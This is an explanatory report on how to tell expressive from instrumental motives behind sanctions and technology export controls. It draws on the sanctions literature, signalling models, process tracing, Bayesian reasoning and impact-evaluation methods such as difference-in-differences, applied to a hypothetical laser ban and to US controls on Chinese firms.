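# Expressive and instrumental motives in technology security policy, and how to tell them apart

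## Expressive and instrumental motives: what the terms mean

Governments usually have more than one reason for restricting trade in technology, imposing economic sanctions or regulating new industries. Political scientists and sociologists call a reason instrumental when officials expect the measure to change what a foreign state or company does, and expressive when officials want to show where they stand, whatever the state or company does next.

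One measure can have both kinds of motive. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last days of 1979, President Jimmy Carter imposed a partial embargo on American grain in January 1980. David Baldwin's *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999/2000) points out that the United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons during 1980, which would have been the largest Russian grain deal on record. An official might have backed the embargo in the hope that losing the grain would discourage a further Soviet advance towards the Persian Gulf. The same official might have backed it because Carter faced an election that year, because allies were watching, or because shipping the grain as if nothing had happened seemed intolerable. The wording of the order would have been the same whatever the reason.

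The sender is the government that imposes a restriction, and the target is the state or firm that has to live under it. A sender acts from an instrumental motive when it adopts or keeps a measure for the change it expects to cause in the target. It acts from an expressive motive when it does so for what the measure shows, whether or not the target changes. Scholars have used "expressive" in several ways, and much of the argument about sanctions comes from that.

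### From symbolic politics to sanctions

In *Class Politics and Status Politics*, part of his 1963 book on the American temperance movement, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield divided politics into three kinds. Class politics is a fight over material resources, with instrumental aims such as a minimum wage, pensions and railroad regulation. Status politics is a fight over prestige, the respect a group can command from others. A law can achieve a status aim on the day it passes, because the legislature has publicly sided with one way of life against another. Gusfield wrote that in such symbolic action "the goal is reached in the behavior itself". He kept the word "expressive" for the third kind, in which people vent feelings without trying to address their cause. His example of a pure case was the dancing manias that followed the Black Death.

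Gusfield's "symbolic" is closer than his "expressive" to what most writers on sanctions have in mind. His status groups want something definite and sometimes get it. His work also shows how easily a symbolic reading can displace an instrumental one. He described the struggle over school desegregation, then under way, as symbolic rather than instrumental, and the editors who reprinted the passage thought this insufficient. Their objection is reasonable, since families who fought for admission to better schools presumably wanted the schooling as well as the principle.

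While Gusfield looked at the people who win a symbolic victory, the political scientist Murray Edelman was more interested in the people whom symbols keep quiet. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished people's interest in resources from their interest in signs that a threat is under control, and argued that public policies can satisfy either. He returned to the idea in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), with the regulation of gas and electricity prices as a main example. If private utilities raised their rates every year or two on their own, customers would protest, but few do when a state commission approves the same increases. Edelman drew on decades of studies which found that such commissions, and the antitrust laws, gave consumers very little protection and often ended up serving the companies. He argued that they survived because the public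 was anxious about the power of big companies and could not tell which price ceilings protected it and which exploited it. He thought people in that state are eager to believe that a well-publicised agency does its job, so politicians who defend the agency still win votes.

This is one of the earliest explanations of why a measure might persist despite evidence against it. Edelman described an effect on the public, but he did not show that legislators set up the commissions to produce it, and he thought that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. A legislator may vote for a price commission for entirely instrumental reasons even if its main effect is to reassure the public. Edelman also accepted that the same act can be a plain fact of life to some people and a symbol to others. His example was the counselling that social workers required of welfare claimants, which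 the social workers saw as help and many claimants saw as interference.

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung brought the terms "instrumental" and "expressive" into the study of international conflict, and he later redefined "expressive". In a 1959 article on pacifism, he called conduct instrumental if it helps to settle a conflict and expressive if it releases the tension a conflict has built up. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, Galtung (1967) wrote about Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain in November 1965. There he described the expressive function of a sanction as giving everyone a clear signal of disapproval when war was out of the question and inaction would look like complicity. The political scientist Kim Richard Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, remarked that the definition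 had changed considerably.

Releasing tension needs no audience and is complete once the sender feels better, whereas a signal needs an audience, which may miss it, disbelieve it or misunderstand it. Writers still mix the two meanings. In *Are Sanctions Instrumental or Expressive?*, for example, the economist Martin Paldam (2025) argues that many sanctions have an expressive purpose, both because politicians can say they are doing something and because their population feels good.

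Baldwin has resisted this way of talking since his 1985 book *Economic Statecraft*, where he called an activity instrumental if people carry it out for its expected results and not for its own sake. By that standard a signal is instrumental, and Baldwin later described the contrast between instrumental and symbolic sanctions as a "false dichotomy". A warship that fires a shot across another ship's bow is trying to influence the other captain, and a government that imposes sanctions to change what other countries think of it is also trying to influence them. If Britain had taken no action against Rhodesia, most countries would have concluded that it approved of the new regime. The sanctions were meant to prevent that conclusion, so judging them requires asking what other countries would have thought of Britain without them.

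He also compares a government that picks sanctions because war would cost too much to people who buy a Chevrolet because they cannot afford a Mercedes. Those buyers do not describe their purchase as merely symbolic. So a low chance of success does not prove that the government was only making a gesture.

Baldwin seems right that signals have a purpose, and the same reasoning applies to voters. A president who wants approval and gains it through an embargo has used a means to an end. But if "instrumental" covers that case too, it covers nearly every deliberate act of government and no longer helps to explain why an embargo continues for decades after it has stopped troubling the target. To explain that, one needs to know whose conduct or opinion the sender was trying to affect.

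Nossal instead argued that a sanction is a punishment, because it responds to an act that the sender considers wrong. The sender may want to compel the offender to stop, or to deter the offender and others from doing the same again. Both purposes concern future behaviour, so later events can show that the sanction failed. The sender may also want retribution, which means making the offender suffer because they deserve it, and a sanction achieves this as soon as it hurts them. A sanction can therefore have a purpose without being an attempt at coercion, and Nossal thought this explained why governments keep using sanctions even though they so rarely change anyone's behaviour.

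His test case was the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Compulsion explains it poorly, because Secretary of State Cyrus Vance himself doubted that Soviet troops would soon withdraw. Deterrence fits the speeches better, but by mid-January the administration was relying for deterrence on a threat to meet any Soviet move into the Gulf with force, which made the sanctions secondary. That left the administration's frequent talk of making the Soviets pay, as when Carter told Congress that the Soviet Union must "pay a concrete price".

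Such speeches are weak evidence of motive, because a president who cared only about the coming election would have chosen much the same words. Nossal accepts that a wish to show leadership at home may have played a part. His theory also has the weakness that if any sanction that hurts is a success, we can no longer use success to tell a wise sanction from a foolish one.

### Four audiences

From here on, this report uses "expressive" in Galtung's 1967 sense, extended to cover a display for any audience. It leaves out the release of tension, because tension is a state of a person's mind. An embargo passes through departments, committees and often a legislature, and it is hard to say whose tension it would release. Baldwin's objection still has force, since an expressive motive in this sense may be as calculating as any other. Retribution counts as expressive when the sender wants to mark a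 wrong and expects no change in conduct. If the sender wants the damage itself, such as a weaker army on the other side, the motive is instrumental.

In *Playing to the Home Crowd* (2011), the political scientist Taehee Whang blames much of the confusion about symbolic sanctions on a failure to say who the audience is. There are four audiences to distinguish.

The target is one of the audiences for a sender's message, and its case is hard to classify. A sender that expresses displeasure to make the target behave differently in future has an instrumental motive, even though it acts through a message. The motive is expressive towards the target only when the sender protests for the record, without expecting the target to change its behaviour.

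Allies are another audience. The sender may want to reassure them, or to go first so that they feel obliged to follow. Carter wrote in his memoirs that he was determined to lead the rest of the world in making the invasion costly.

Third parties are states outside the dispute. Some may be tempted to copy the target, and others will judge the sender by what it does or fails to do, as Britain feared over Rhodesia.

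The public at home includes voters, legislators and organised interests. During the Iran hostage crisis, Carter banned imports of Iranian oil. Whang quotes two scholars who observed that many people thought the embargo was better at bolstering the president than at bringing the hostages home.

### Signals and their price

Foreign audiences have good reason to be sceptical of displays, because any government can announce that it cares deeply about an issue, even if it would back down under slight pressure. A government can get round this problem with a costly signal, which is an action that conveys resolve because a government without resolve would not accept the losses it would bring.

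For example, suppose that a resolved government values the matter in dispute at 10, an unresolved one values it at 2, and a rival will give way to any government it believes to be resolved. If sending the signal lowers a government's payoff by 1, both kinds gain by sending it (9 and 1 respectively), so the rival cannot tell them apart. If it lowers the payoff by 4, the resolved government still gains 6, but the unresolved one would lose 2 and stays silent, so the rival can tell which is which.

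James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends something at the outset that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it gives up nothing now but arranges to suffer later if it backs down, typically by making a public threat that its own voters will hold it to. The political loss a leader suffers for backing down from a public position is called an audience cost.

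Real measures usually mix sunk and tied-hands costs, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the rival does. Reducible costs are paid now, but a government can partly recover them if it carries out its threat. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A standing export control looks more like the upkeep, since the sender's own firms lose sales year after year. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If that holds outside the laboratory, few foreign governments will take seriously a control that costs the sender's exporters almost nothing.

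The evidence on whether leaders think this way is mixed. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals affected how these politicians judged another side's resolve. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reexamined the examples of sinking costs that scholars usually give and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states would rather spend the same resources on improving their chances in a war or paying some of its costs in advance.

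These findings are compatible. Spending makes a gesture more convincing, but a government that has to spend money would like to get something else for it too. If technology restrictions follow the same pattern, expensive restrictions that are only gestures should be rare, and mixed motives should be normal. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence policy by examining pledges whose makers face consequences if they break them.

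### Why a leader might choose a measure that will probably fail

At home the price of a measure works the other way. Voters do not need proof of resolve as a rival does, and a leader would prefer to please them cheaply. Whang sets out the leader's position in a formula, here with simpler letters:

U = P·B − (1 − P)·C + A − K

U is the value to the sender of imposing the measure. P is the chance that it succeeds, B is the gain if it does, and C is the cost if the target stands firm. K is the cost of imposing it, which the sender bears either way. A is the audience benefit, the political gain a leader gets from acting whether or not the action works. Whang sets the value of doing nothing at zero, so the leader goes ahead whenever U is zero or more.

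Suppose a measure has a one in twenty chance of success, so P = 0.05, and let B = 10, C = 1 and K = 0.5. The expected benefit of success is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The risk of failure subtracts 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and imposing the measure subtracts another 0.5. Without an audience benefit the total is −0.95, so a leader who cared only about the target would not impose it. With A = 2 the total is +1.05, although the target and the chance of success are unchanged. P would have to rise to about 0.14 for results alone to justify the measure.

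Whang goes further and argues that in practice K and the terms for winning and losing are often close to zero. A sender's trade with the target is usually much less than 1 per cent of its economy, and suspending aid costs it nothing. The public shares the cost, while the leader gets the benefit. This leaves U = A. Whang tested this against the approval ratings of American presidents and found that they rise when a president imposes sanctions.

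The formula does not prove that failing sanctions are for show. It values inaction at zero, but inaction can leave a government worse off. If war or silence would give the government a payoff below −0.95, the sanction is the least bad option even if A is zero. This is Baldwin's argument about choice.

The other concerns B. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Daniel Drezner (1998) complained that scholars often explain sanctions away as symbolic politics, and built a model in which both sides anticipate future disputes. A sender that expects many more disputes with the target will impose sanctions even at some cost to itself, but a target with the same expectation will concede less. The sanctions that look most futile may therefore come from senders making a long-term instrumental calculation. Drezner's statistical tests supported the model.

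The formula covers the decision to impose a measure, but the same numbers can be applied to the decision to keep one. Suppose that the government has already spent K and the target has not complied. Whang's C includes the political penalty for lifting sanctions without having obtained compliance, so ending the measure now means a certain loss of 1 for the leader. Carrying on, with the same slim chance of success, is worth 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, which is better by 0.55. The leader therefore does better to carry on if the running costs are below 0.55, even with no audience benefit included. Most of the 0.55 comes from the remaining chance of the big prize. So officials can keep a measure despite poor evidence because they still want the result and would face a political penalty for stopping.

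### Motive and effect

A government's reason for acting is separate from the consequence of the act. Suppose a government stops sales of a special laser to a rival's missile programme. Its motive may be instrumental (to slow the programme) or expressive (to show disapproval), and in either case the ban may or may not slow the programme, which gives four possibilities.

| | The missile programme slows | The missile programme does not slow |
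|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental motive:** officials want to delay the missiles | The rival has no other supplier, and the plan works | The rival buys a similar laser elsewhere, and the plan fails |
| **Expressive motive:** officials want to show firmness to voters and allies | The rival has no other supplier, and the missiles are late although nobody was counting on it | The rival buys a similar laser elsewhere, and the voters approve anyway |

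Whether the programme slows depends on the supply of lasers, which is the same whatever the officials intended, so evidence about the missiles cannot settle what their motive was. Paldam comes close to the mistake of inferring motive from weak effects when he reasons that decision makers know sanctions have modest effects and so must often want something else from them. They may, but Drezner and Baldwin both describe governments that know the odds and still act for the sake of results. The opposite mistake is to credit the officials with foresight because the missiles were late.

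An expressive measure can also fail to achieve its purpose. The allies may keep selling lasers, or the voters may never hear of the ban, and neither column of the table would show this.

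## Signs that separate one motive from the other

If the progress of the missiles cannot show why officials banned the laser, the evidence has to come from how they wrote the ban, what they spent on it, when they acted and what they did when it leaked. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but officials who want to delay a missile have to do certain things that officials who only want to look firm can leave undone. Wang (2026) makes the general argument that different causes can produce the same type of outcome, but the outcomes usually differ in their features, which an investigator can check against what each suspected cause would have produced. For example, two laser bans with the same title may differ in their budgets, exemptions and end dates.

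Eight signs help separate expressive motives from instrumental ones. None is proof, because each has at least one ordinary cause that would produce it whatever the officials wanted.

### What officials write into the measure

A measurable aim is the easiest sign of an instrumental motive to look for, because officials who want a result need a way to recognise it and tend to name one. Auditors can check whether an order delayed a missile's first flight by two years, but an order meant to hold a regime accountable achieves its aim when the president signs it. A Hoover Institution report on sanctions against authoritarian regimes, based on case studies and interviews with sanctions experts, likewise links effective sanctions to a specific objective. Officials who want a result may still leave the aim vague, because a published target would show the rival which part of the programme to protect,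 or because allies who agree on a ban may not agree on its purpose. Officials may also include a precise figure only because it sounds serious.

The conditions for ending a measure are a related sign. A sender that wants the target to change course has to say what would bring relief, because a target that expects the ban to continue whatever it does has no reason to give way. Officials who want a display may set no conditions, or set ones that no government could accept and stay in power. But missing conditions have a strong innocent explanation. If the aim is to keep lasers out of missiles for as long as possible, the target has no conditions to meet, and one would instead expect regular reviews of whether the laser still matters and whether other countries now sell it. Harsh conditions can also be an opening bid, or a sign that legislators do not trust the president to hold out, which may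 be why Congress wrote terms for ending the Cuban embargo into a statute in 1996.

Exemptions show which sales officials were unwilling to lose. If the purpose is to slow the missile's development, we would expect officials to exempt lasers that missile engineers cannot use or that the rival can easily buy elsewhere. If the purpose is display, we would expect them to exempt whatever would lose votes at home, however useful it is to the rival. In *Designing foreign policy* (2014), McLean and Whang argue that two domestic groups influence sanctions. Voters expect some response to an international dispute, so leaders impose sanctions to show competence. Exporters then want to limit their own losses, and Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* reports McLean and Whang's finding that exporters seem able to lobby for exceptions and limits.

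An exemption for a large exporter can still serve the ban's aim if the export income pays for research that keeps the sender's lasers ahead. Exemptions may also point to rent-seeking, which is lobbying for a rule because it protects the lobbyist's income. *Sanctioning South Africa* (1989) treats sanctions as trade regulation that arises from domestic politics, and on that view an import ban might survive because a domestic producer likes it. An analyst can rank the goods by their use to the missile programme and by their sales value to domestic firms, then see which ranking better predicts the exemptions.

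### What they spend and what they repair

Officials who want a ban to work have to fund shipment checks, while officials who want only the announcement can stop there. But weak enforcement can also result from a small budget. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) addresses the same problem with laws against squatting and street vending in Latin American cities. Holland defines forbearance as a government's choice not to enforce a law when it could, a choice it can later reverse. If a state lacks staff, enforcement should be weak everywhere, so a law that inspectors apply strictly in one district and ignore in the next suggests a choice. *Forbearance* develops several methods for distinguishing politicians who cannot enforce a law from those who will not.

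A small enforcement budget may be deliberate, however, because governments can withdraw resources to avoid enforcing a rule. One therefore has to ask who set the budget, how much the agency requested, and whether the same government funded rules it cared about more.

A government can also use slack enforcement to send a message. In Holland's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Similarly, a government could use the laser ban to impress the public and its slack enforcement to reassure exporters.

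How officials handle loopholes is another sign of their motive, since almost any restriction leaks. Firms ship a restricted laser through a third country or redesign it to fall just below the legal limit, as Nvidia redesigned its chips for China after the first American limits of 2022. Officials with an instrumental motive look for leaks and close the big ones first, while those with an expressive motive can wait until a newspaper finds one. But officials with an instrumental motive may also leave a loophole open because closing it would do more harm than the leak, an ally has to agree first, or investigators want to watch who uses it. Closing a loophole is better evidence of an instrumental motive when nobody outside the government was asking for it, because a firm that has lost sales to a competitor's redesigned laser has its own reasons to demand a stricter limit.

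### When they act and how they take bad news

A leader who acts for show is likely to act when the public is watching, such as shortly before an election or just after a scandal, while one who acts for results is likely to act when new information about the threat arrives. Holland cites research by Min and Golden in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where electricity losses spiked before elections and were concentrated among wealthy landowners. The timing implies that somebody relaxed enforcement against electricity theft before elections.

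Some coincidences in timing mean nothing, though, because the United States holds federal elections every two years, and a quarter of all dates fall within the six months before one. Approval ratings are ambiguous as well. Walentek points out that presidents may want a decisive act abroad when their ratings have slumped, but may also feel secure enough to risk one when their ratings are rising.

Scandals are harder to interpret, because officials may have learned something new from them. When Congress tightened controls on commercial satellites at the end of the 1990s, after allegations that American firms had helped China with its rockets, either motive could have led it to act. Evidence of what officials knew beforehand can help separate the two. If the intelligence services had reported the laser sales two years before the newspapers did, and officials had not acted, the scandal was news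 only to the public, and the ban was probably a response to public attention.

An audit may later find that the rival has bought similar lasers elsewhere and that the missiles are on schedule. Officials who wanted a delay should then press the other supplier, redraw the list of goods or drop the ban, while those who wanted a display have no reason to change anything and may adopt a new stated aim that the audit did not examine. The ban's survival is weak evidence of an expressive motive, because a leader with purely instrumental aims may also keep a failing measure, as the figures for Whang's formula showed. Officials may also have good reason to doubt the audit. It is more useful to know whether they paid for it, disputed its methods or never asked for figures.

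### What they write in private

Private records are better evidence than speeches. Officials who want a delay will write to each other about suppliers, quantities and dates, while officials who want a display will write about headlines, allies and votes. For both kinds of document, Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise investigators to treat the fact that a particular source made a statement as the evidence, and to ask how likely that source was to make it under each explanation. A minister's public promise that the ban will delay the missiles is as weak as evidence as Carter's speeches on Afghanistan. A public admission that the ban will not delay them is stronger evidence because it is awkward for the minister to make.

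Nossal gives examples of awkward statements. George Shultz, who became Secretary of State in July 1982, said that month that using trade sanctions as an instrument of diplomacy was "a bad idea". Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher denied that sanctions against South Africa would work, yet both eagerly used them against the Soviet Union. This does not prove that Reagan and Thatcher only wanted to show disapproval of Moscow. They may have thought that sanctions work in some cases and not in others, or they may have called the South African ones useless because they opposed them for other reasons.

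Archives can also mislead, because offices write about what their jobs cover. A president's press office writes about headlines and a technical agency writes about lasers, whatever the president's motive. A memo about votes is therefore stronger evidence of motive when an engineer wrote it than when a press officer did.

### Tracing one case

Walentek looked for such signs across 145 episodes to find out why governments impose sanctions jointly. He derived different predictions from the two motives. If governments want results, each coalition member is tempted to let the others enforce the sanctions while it goes on trading, so cooperation should be easier for governments that deal with each other for years and have a record of commitment. If leaders want public approval, their ratings should rise when they impose sanctions, and rise more when the sanctions are joint. The odds of joint action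 were about 4 per cent higher for each extra year that the main sender had belonged to the organisation coordinating the sanctions, and Walentek concluded that the evidence favours the instrumental explanation.

The weakness is that a government that only wanted to look like a leader would also find it easier to gather a coalition in an organisation it had belonged to for decades. We also cannot tell from the pattern what happened inside any one government.

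Political scientists use process tracing to test an explanation against the sequence of events in a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, stresses that the researcher must first describe each step properly, because analysing a change requires knowing the situations before and after it. An instrumental sequence for the laser ban might begin in March, when intelligence officers report that the missile depends on the laser. Officials study who else sells it in April, the ban follows in June, and inspectors visit exporters in the autumn. An expressive sequence might begin with a newspaper reporting the sales in March. The opposition attacks the president, the ban appears within a week, and officials study other suppliers only after the ban, or never.

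Collier classifies the evidence by how much it can prove, using categories from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. If officials wanted to delay the missiles, for example, somebody in the government must at least have wondered whether the rival could buy the laser elsewhere. If nobody did, the instrumental explanation is seriously weakened. Evidence that somebody did would not rule out the expressive explanation, because careful officials might ask the same question before making a gesture.

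Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation when found, but its absence does little to weaken that explanation. A note in which the president writes that the ban will not affect the missiles but will quieten the Senate would nearly settle the question. Not finding one would prove little, because few presidents write such notes. Collier also describes a weaker test, the straw in the wind, which shifts the odds only slightly, and a doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest.

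Collier teaches the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies of a blow to the head. The suspect Simpson carried a possible weapon, which keeps him under suspicion but doesn't prove his guilt. Someone had drugged the stable boy's supper, which came from the trainer's household, and this is much stronger evidence that the plot began there. Collier warns that the categories are not rigid, and that the same clue may be a straw in the wind to one researcher and a smoking gun to another, depending on what they already know.

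### Adding up the signs

Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether, because evidence differs by degree. They prefer Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. For two rival explanations it takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose an investigator starts with no reason to favour either motive for the laser ban, so the odds are 1 to 1, and then finds three pieces of evidence.

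- The agency hired more inspectors. The investigator thinks this 60 per cent likely if the motive was instrumental and 20 per cent likely if it was expressive, which gives a ratio of 3.
- The agency closed a loophole within months. The figures are 50 and 25 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.
- The president announced the ban a few weeks before an election. The figures are 20 and 40 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and counts against the instrumental motive.

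Multiplying them gives odds of 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to 1 that the motive was instrumental, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent.

That figure assumes that each finding adds new information. Suppose the investigator learns that the new inspectors noticed the loophole and had it closed. Given the hiring, we would expect the repair under either motive, so the ratio for the repair falls from 2 to 1. The odds become 1 × 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability drops to 60 per cent. If the hiring only partly explains the repair, the ratio lies somewhere between 1 and 2, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about 69 per cent.

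Fairfield and Charman insist that researchers judge each piece of evidence given what they have already counted. In their example, an informant tells a researcher in December a story that a newspaper printed in May. The informant may have read it there. The eight signs are especially prone to double counting, because one energetic official can be responsible for several of them, such as a clear aim, a larger staff and quick repairs.

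The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially thought the instrumental motive a quarter as likely as the expressive one would end at odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, on the original three findings. Fairfield and Charman suggest publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds. They also suggest calling evidence decisive when the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. Even if every sign had a ratio of 3 and all of them pointed the same way, it would take seven independent signs to pass that mark. So in most cases the signs will only leave an investigator leaning towards an answer.

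Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary. The numbers mainly help historians locate a disagreement. If one historian gives the hiring of inspectors a ratio of 3 and another gives it 1.2, they know to argue about that piece of evidence. Bennett (2022) writes in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book on the method, that the logic can also help without the numbers.

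### Many actors, mixed motives, and whether motive matters

People in the same government may support a technology ban for different reasons. The senator who sponsors it may be position-taking, which means taking a public stand for the credit it brings. The engineer who enforces it may care only about missiles, and the president may want the senator's vote on something else. It makes little sense to look for a single motive behind such a measure, but one can still ask what motivates the people who make each decision. Legislators set the budget, an agency repairs the loopholes, and the president often picks the date, so the budget, the repairs and the timing are evidence about different people.

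Those who enforce a law can want something very different from those who wrote it. Holland's example is President Barack Obama, who in 2012 suspended the deportation of young illegal immigrants although the law ordered it and the authorities had the money and agents to do it. The motives of whoever has the power to end a measure matter most in explaining why it persists. Writing an executive measure into statute, known as codification, moves that power from the president to the legislature.

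The arithmetic assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true, so mixed motives are a problem for it. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017), Sherry Zaks observes that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and Collier has since endorsed a wider view of how rival explanations can relate. Fairfield and Charman address the problem by including mixed motives among the explanations. For presidents who broke protectionist promises, they list five possible motives: predominantly the good of the voters, both but mostly the good of the voters, both about equally, both but mostly private gain, and predominantly private gain.

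In the case of the laser ban, evidence that seemed fairly strong against a purely expressive motive is much weaker once mixtures are possible. If the five mixtures start with equal odds, and the evidence is 3 times as likely under the most instrumental mixture as under the most expressive, and about 2.3, 1.7 and 1.3 times as likely under the three in between, then the two mixtures in which the instrumental motive dominates have a combined probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the simple comparison.

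The government should keep the ban if it slows the missiles and lift it if it does not, but predicting what the government will do also requires knowing its motive. With the figures used earlier for Whang's formula, the gain from continuing a failing ban rather than lifting it is 11P before running costs, where P is the chance of success. If the running costs are 0.33, a leader who cares only about the missiles will give up once new evidence pushes P below 0.03. If voters also reward the leader by 0.4 for standing firm, the reward exceeds the running costs, and no finding about lasers will end the ban, even one that puts P at zero.

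Motive therefore predicts whether new evidence will change the policy. A better study might overturn an instrumental ban, but critics of an expressive one would do better to wait until the audience loses interest or to offer the leader an easier way to look firm.

An investigator can test this prediction only if the signs used to infer the motive exclude how officials respond to bad news. Otherwise the investigator reasons in a circle, calling a ban expressive because officials ignored the evidence and then citing the expressive motive to explain why they ignored it. The test also requires a finding about the ban's effect that officials cannot easily dismiss, which is hard to obtain when nobody can see how the missile programme would have gone without the ban.

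## Measuring what a policy achieved

Nobody can see when the rival would have finished its missiles without the laser ban, so officials tend to report what they can count, such as licences refused or fines collected. These figures measure early steps toward delaying the missiles, and a ban can do well on them without causing any delay.

### From adoption to outcome

A government adopts a rule, and someone has to enforce it. Enforcement should lead firms to comply. Their compliance should change what the target does, and that should change the outcome officials care about.

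| Link | For the laser ban | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The ban becomes law | Nobody pays for inspectors |
| Enforcement | Inspectors check shipments and fine offenders | Exporters use a third country that the inspectors do not watch |
| Compliance | The sender's firms stop selling | Another country's firms sell the rival a similar laser |
| Changed behaviour | The rival's engineers work without the laser | They invent a substitute, or something else was holding up the missiles |
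| Changed outcome | The missiles are late | The delay has another cause |

A ban's effect on a rival's supply depends on several factors that multiply together. Suppose that firms in the country imposing a ban supply half of the rival's lasers, that the ban stops 80 per cent of those sales, and that the rival replaces three-quarters of the lost lasers from elsewhere. The rival's supply falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, even though inspectors could correctly report that they stopped 80 per cent of the trade.

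Evaluators call a written account of how a measure is supposed to achieve its aim a theory of change. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, asks evaluators to set out how a measure should work, what it assumes and what evidence supports each assumption. The guidance covers AI tools that the government itself uses, but the same exercise would suit an export ban. Officials banning exports of a laser, for instance, would have to write down the assumption that no other country sells it, which somebody could then check.

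In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require licences for a list of civilian goods when the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to military users in China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed the Chinese firms that had been buying such goods in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. Relative to similar firms, these firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of the earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so they did not make up the loss by buying from other countries.

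Judged by those results alone, the rule was a success, but the same firms also raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, and Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many patents related to them as before. If the rule was meant to hold back Chinese technology, it had the opposite effect on research. It may still have delayed a weapon, because patents are a poor guide to weapons, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that progress in such sensitive fields is hard to measure.

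### Difference-in-differences

What would have happened without a measure is its counterfactual. The crudest way to estimate it is to assume that nothing would have changed, and to credit the measure with everything that did. Suppose research spending at the firms that a control affects rises from 100 to 150. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 50. But if spending at comparable firms outside the control rose from 100 to 120 over the same years, the affected firms would probably have reached about 120 anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

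(150 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 30

The answer is right only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the control. If the target's government had just begun subsidising the affected firms, and the subsidy alone would have taken them to 140, the control added 10, not 30. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they cannot rule out a subsidy that began in the same year as the control.

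The method also assumes that firms did not react in advance. If they heard about the control early and raised their spending from 90 to 100 in preparation, the starting figure of 100 already includes part of the effect, and the estimate of 30 is too low by 10.

Both assumptions matter for the 2007 rule. The Bureau's draft of July 2006 covered 77 categories of product. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military use, the size of American exports and the supply from other countries, and dropped 18 categories. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported the remaining 59 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The second group is a much better comparison than shoe factories would be, because officials had once thought all 77 categories worth controlling. However, officials kept the goods with stronger military uses, and the Chinese state may have had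 its own reasons to support the firms that needed them. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk of this bias by comparing firms within the same county and year and by repeating the analysis with other methods. Firms also had 11 months' notice of the final rule, and Liu and colleagues measure year-by-year changes against 2006, when some firms may already have been preparing.

The quality of the data can matter as much as the method. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. They estimate that listing cut a Chinese firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, but did not significantly change its solvency. They conclude that listing shrinks firms but does not usually close them. However, only 149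 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data for the analysis, including three years of accounts after listing. This excluded firms that closed within two years, which weakens the conclusion about survival. They also could not see whether listed firms moved business into new companies, in which case some of the lost revenue continued under another name.

The choice of indicator can also change the conclusion. Several earlier studies found that Entity List firms became more research-intensive, meaning they spent more on research relative to their size. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending itself, but a fall in total assets. A firm that spends 10 on research and owns assets of 100 has an intensity of 10 per cent. If its assets fall to 64 and its research spending stays at 10, its intensity rises to 15.6 per cent.

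### Synthetic control

When a policy has only one target and no single country resembles it, researchers can build a comparison by mixing several countries. Suppose the rival spent 44 on laser research two years before the ban and 50 in the year before it. Country A spent 36 and 40, and country B spent 56 and 65. A mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B matches the rival in both years. If A then spends 50 and B spends 80 in the year after the ban, the rival's predicted spending without the ban is 62. If the rival spends 55, the estimated effect of the ban is −7.

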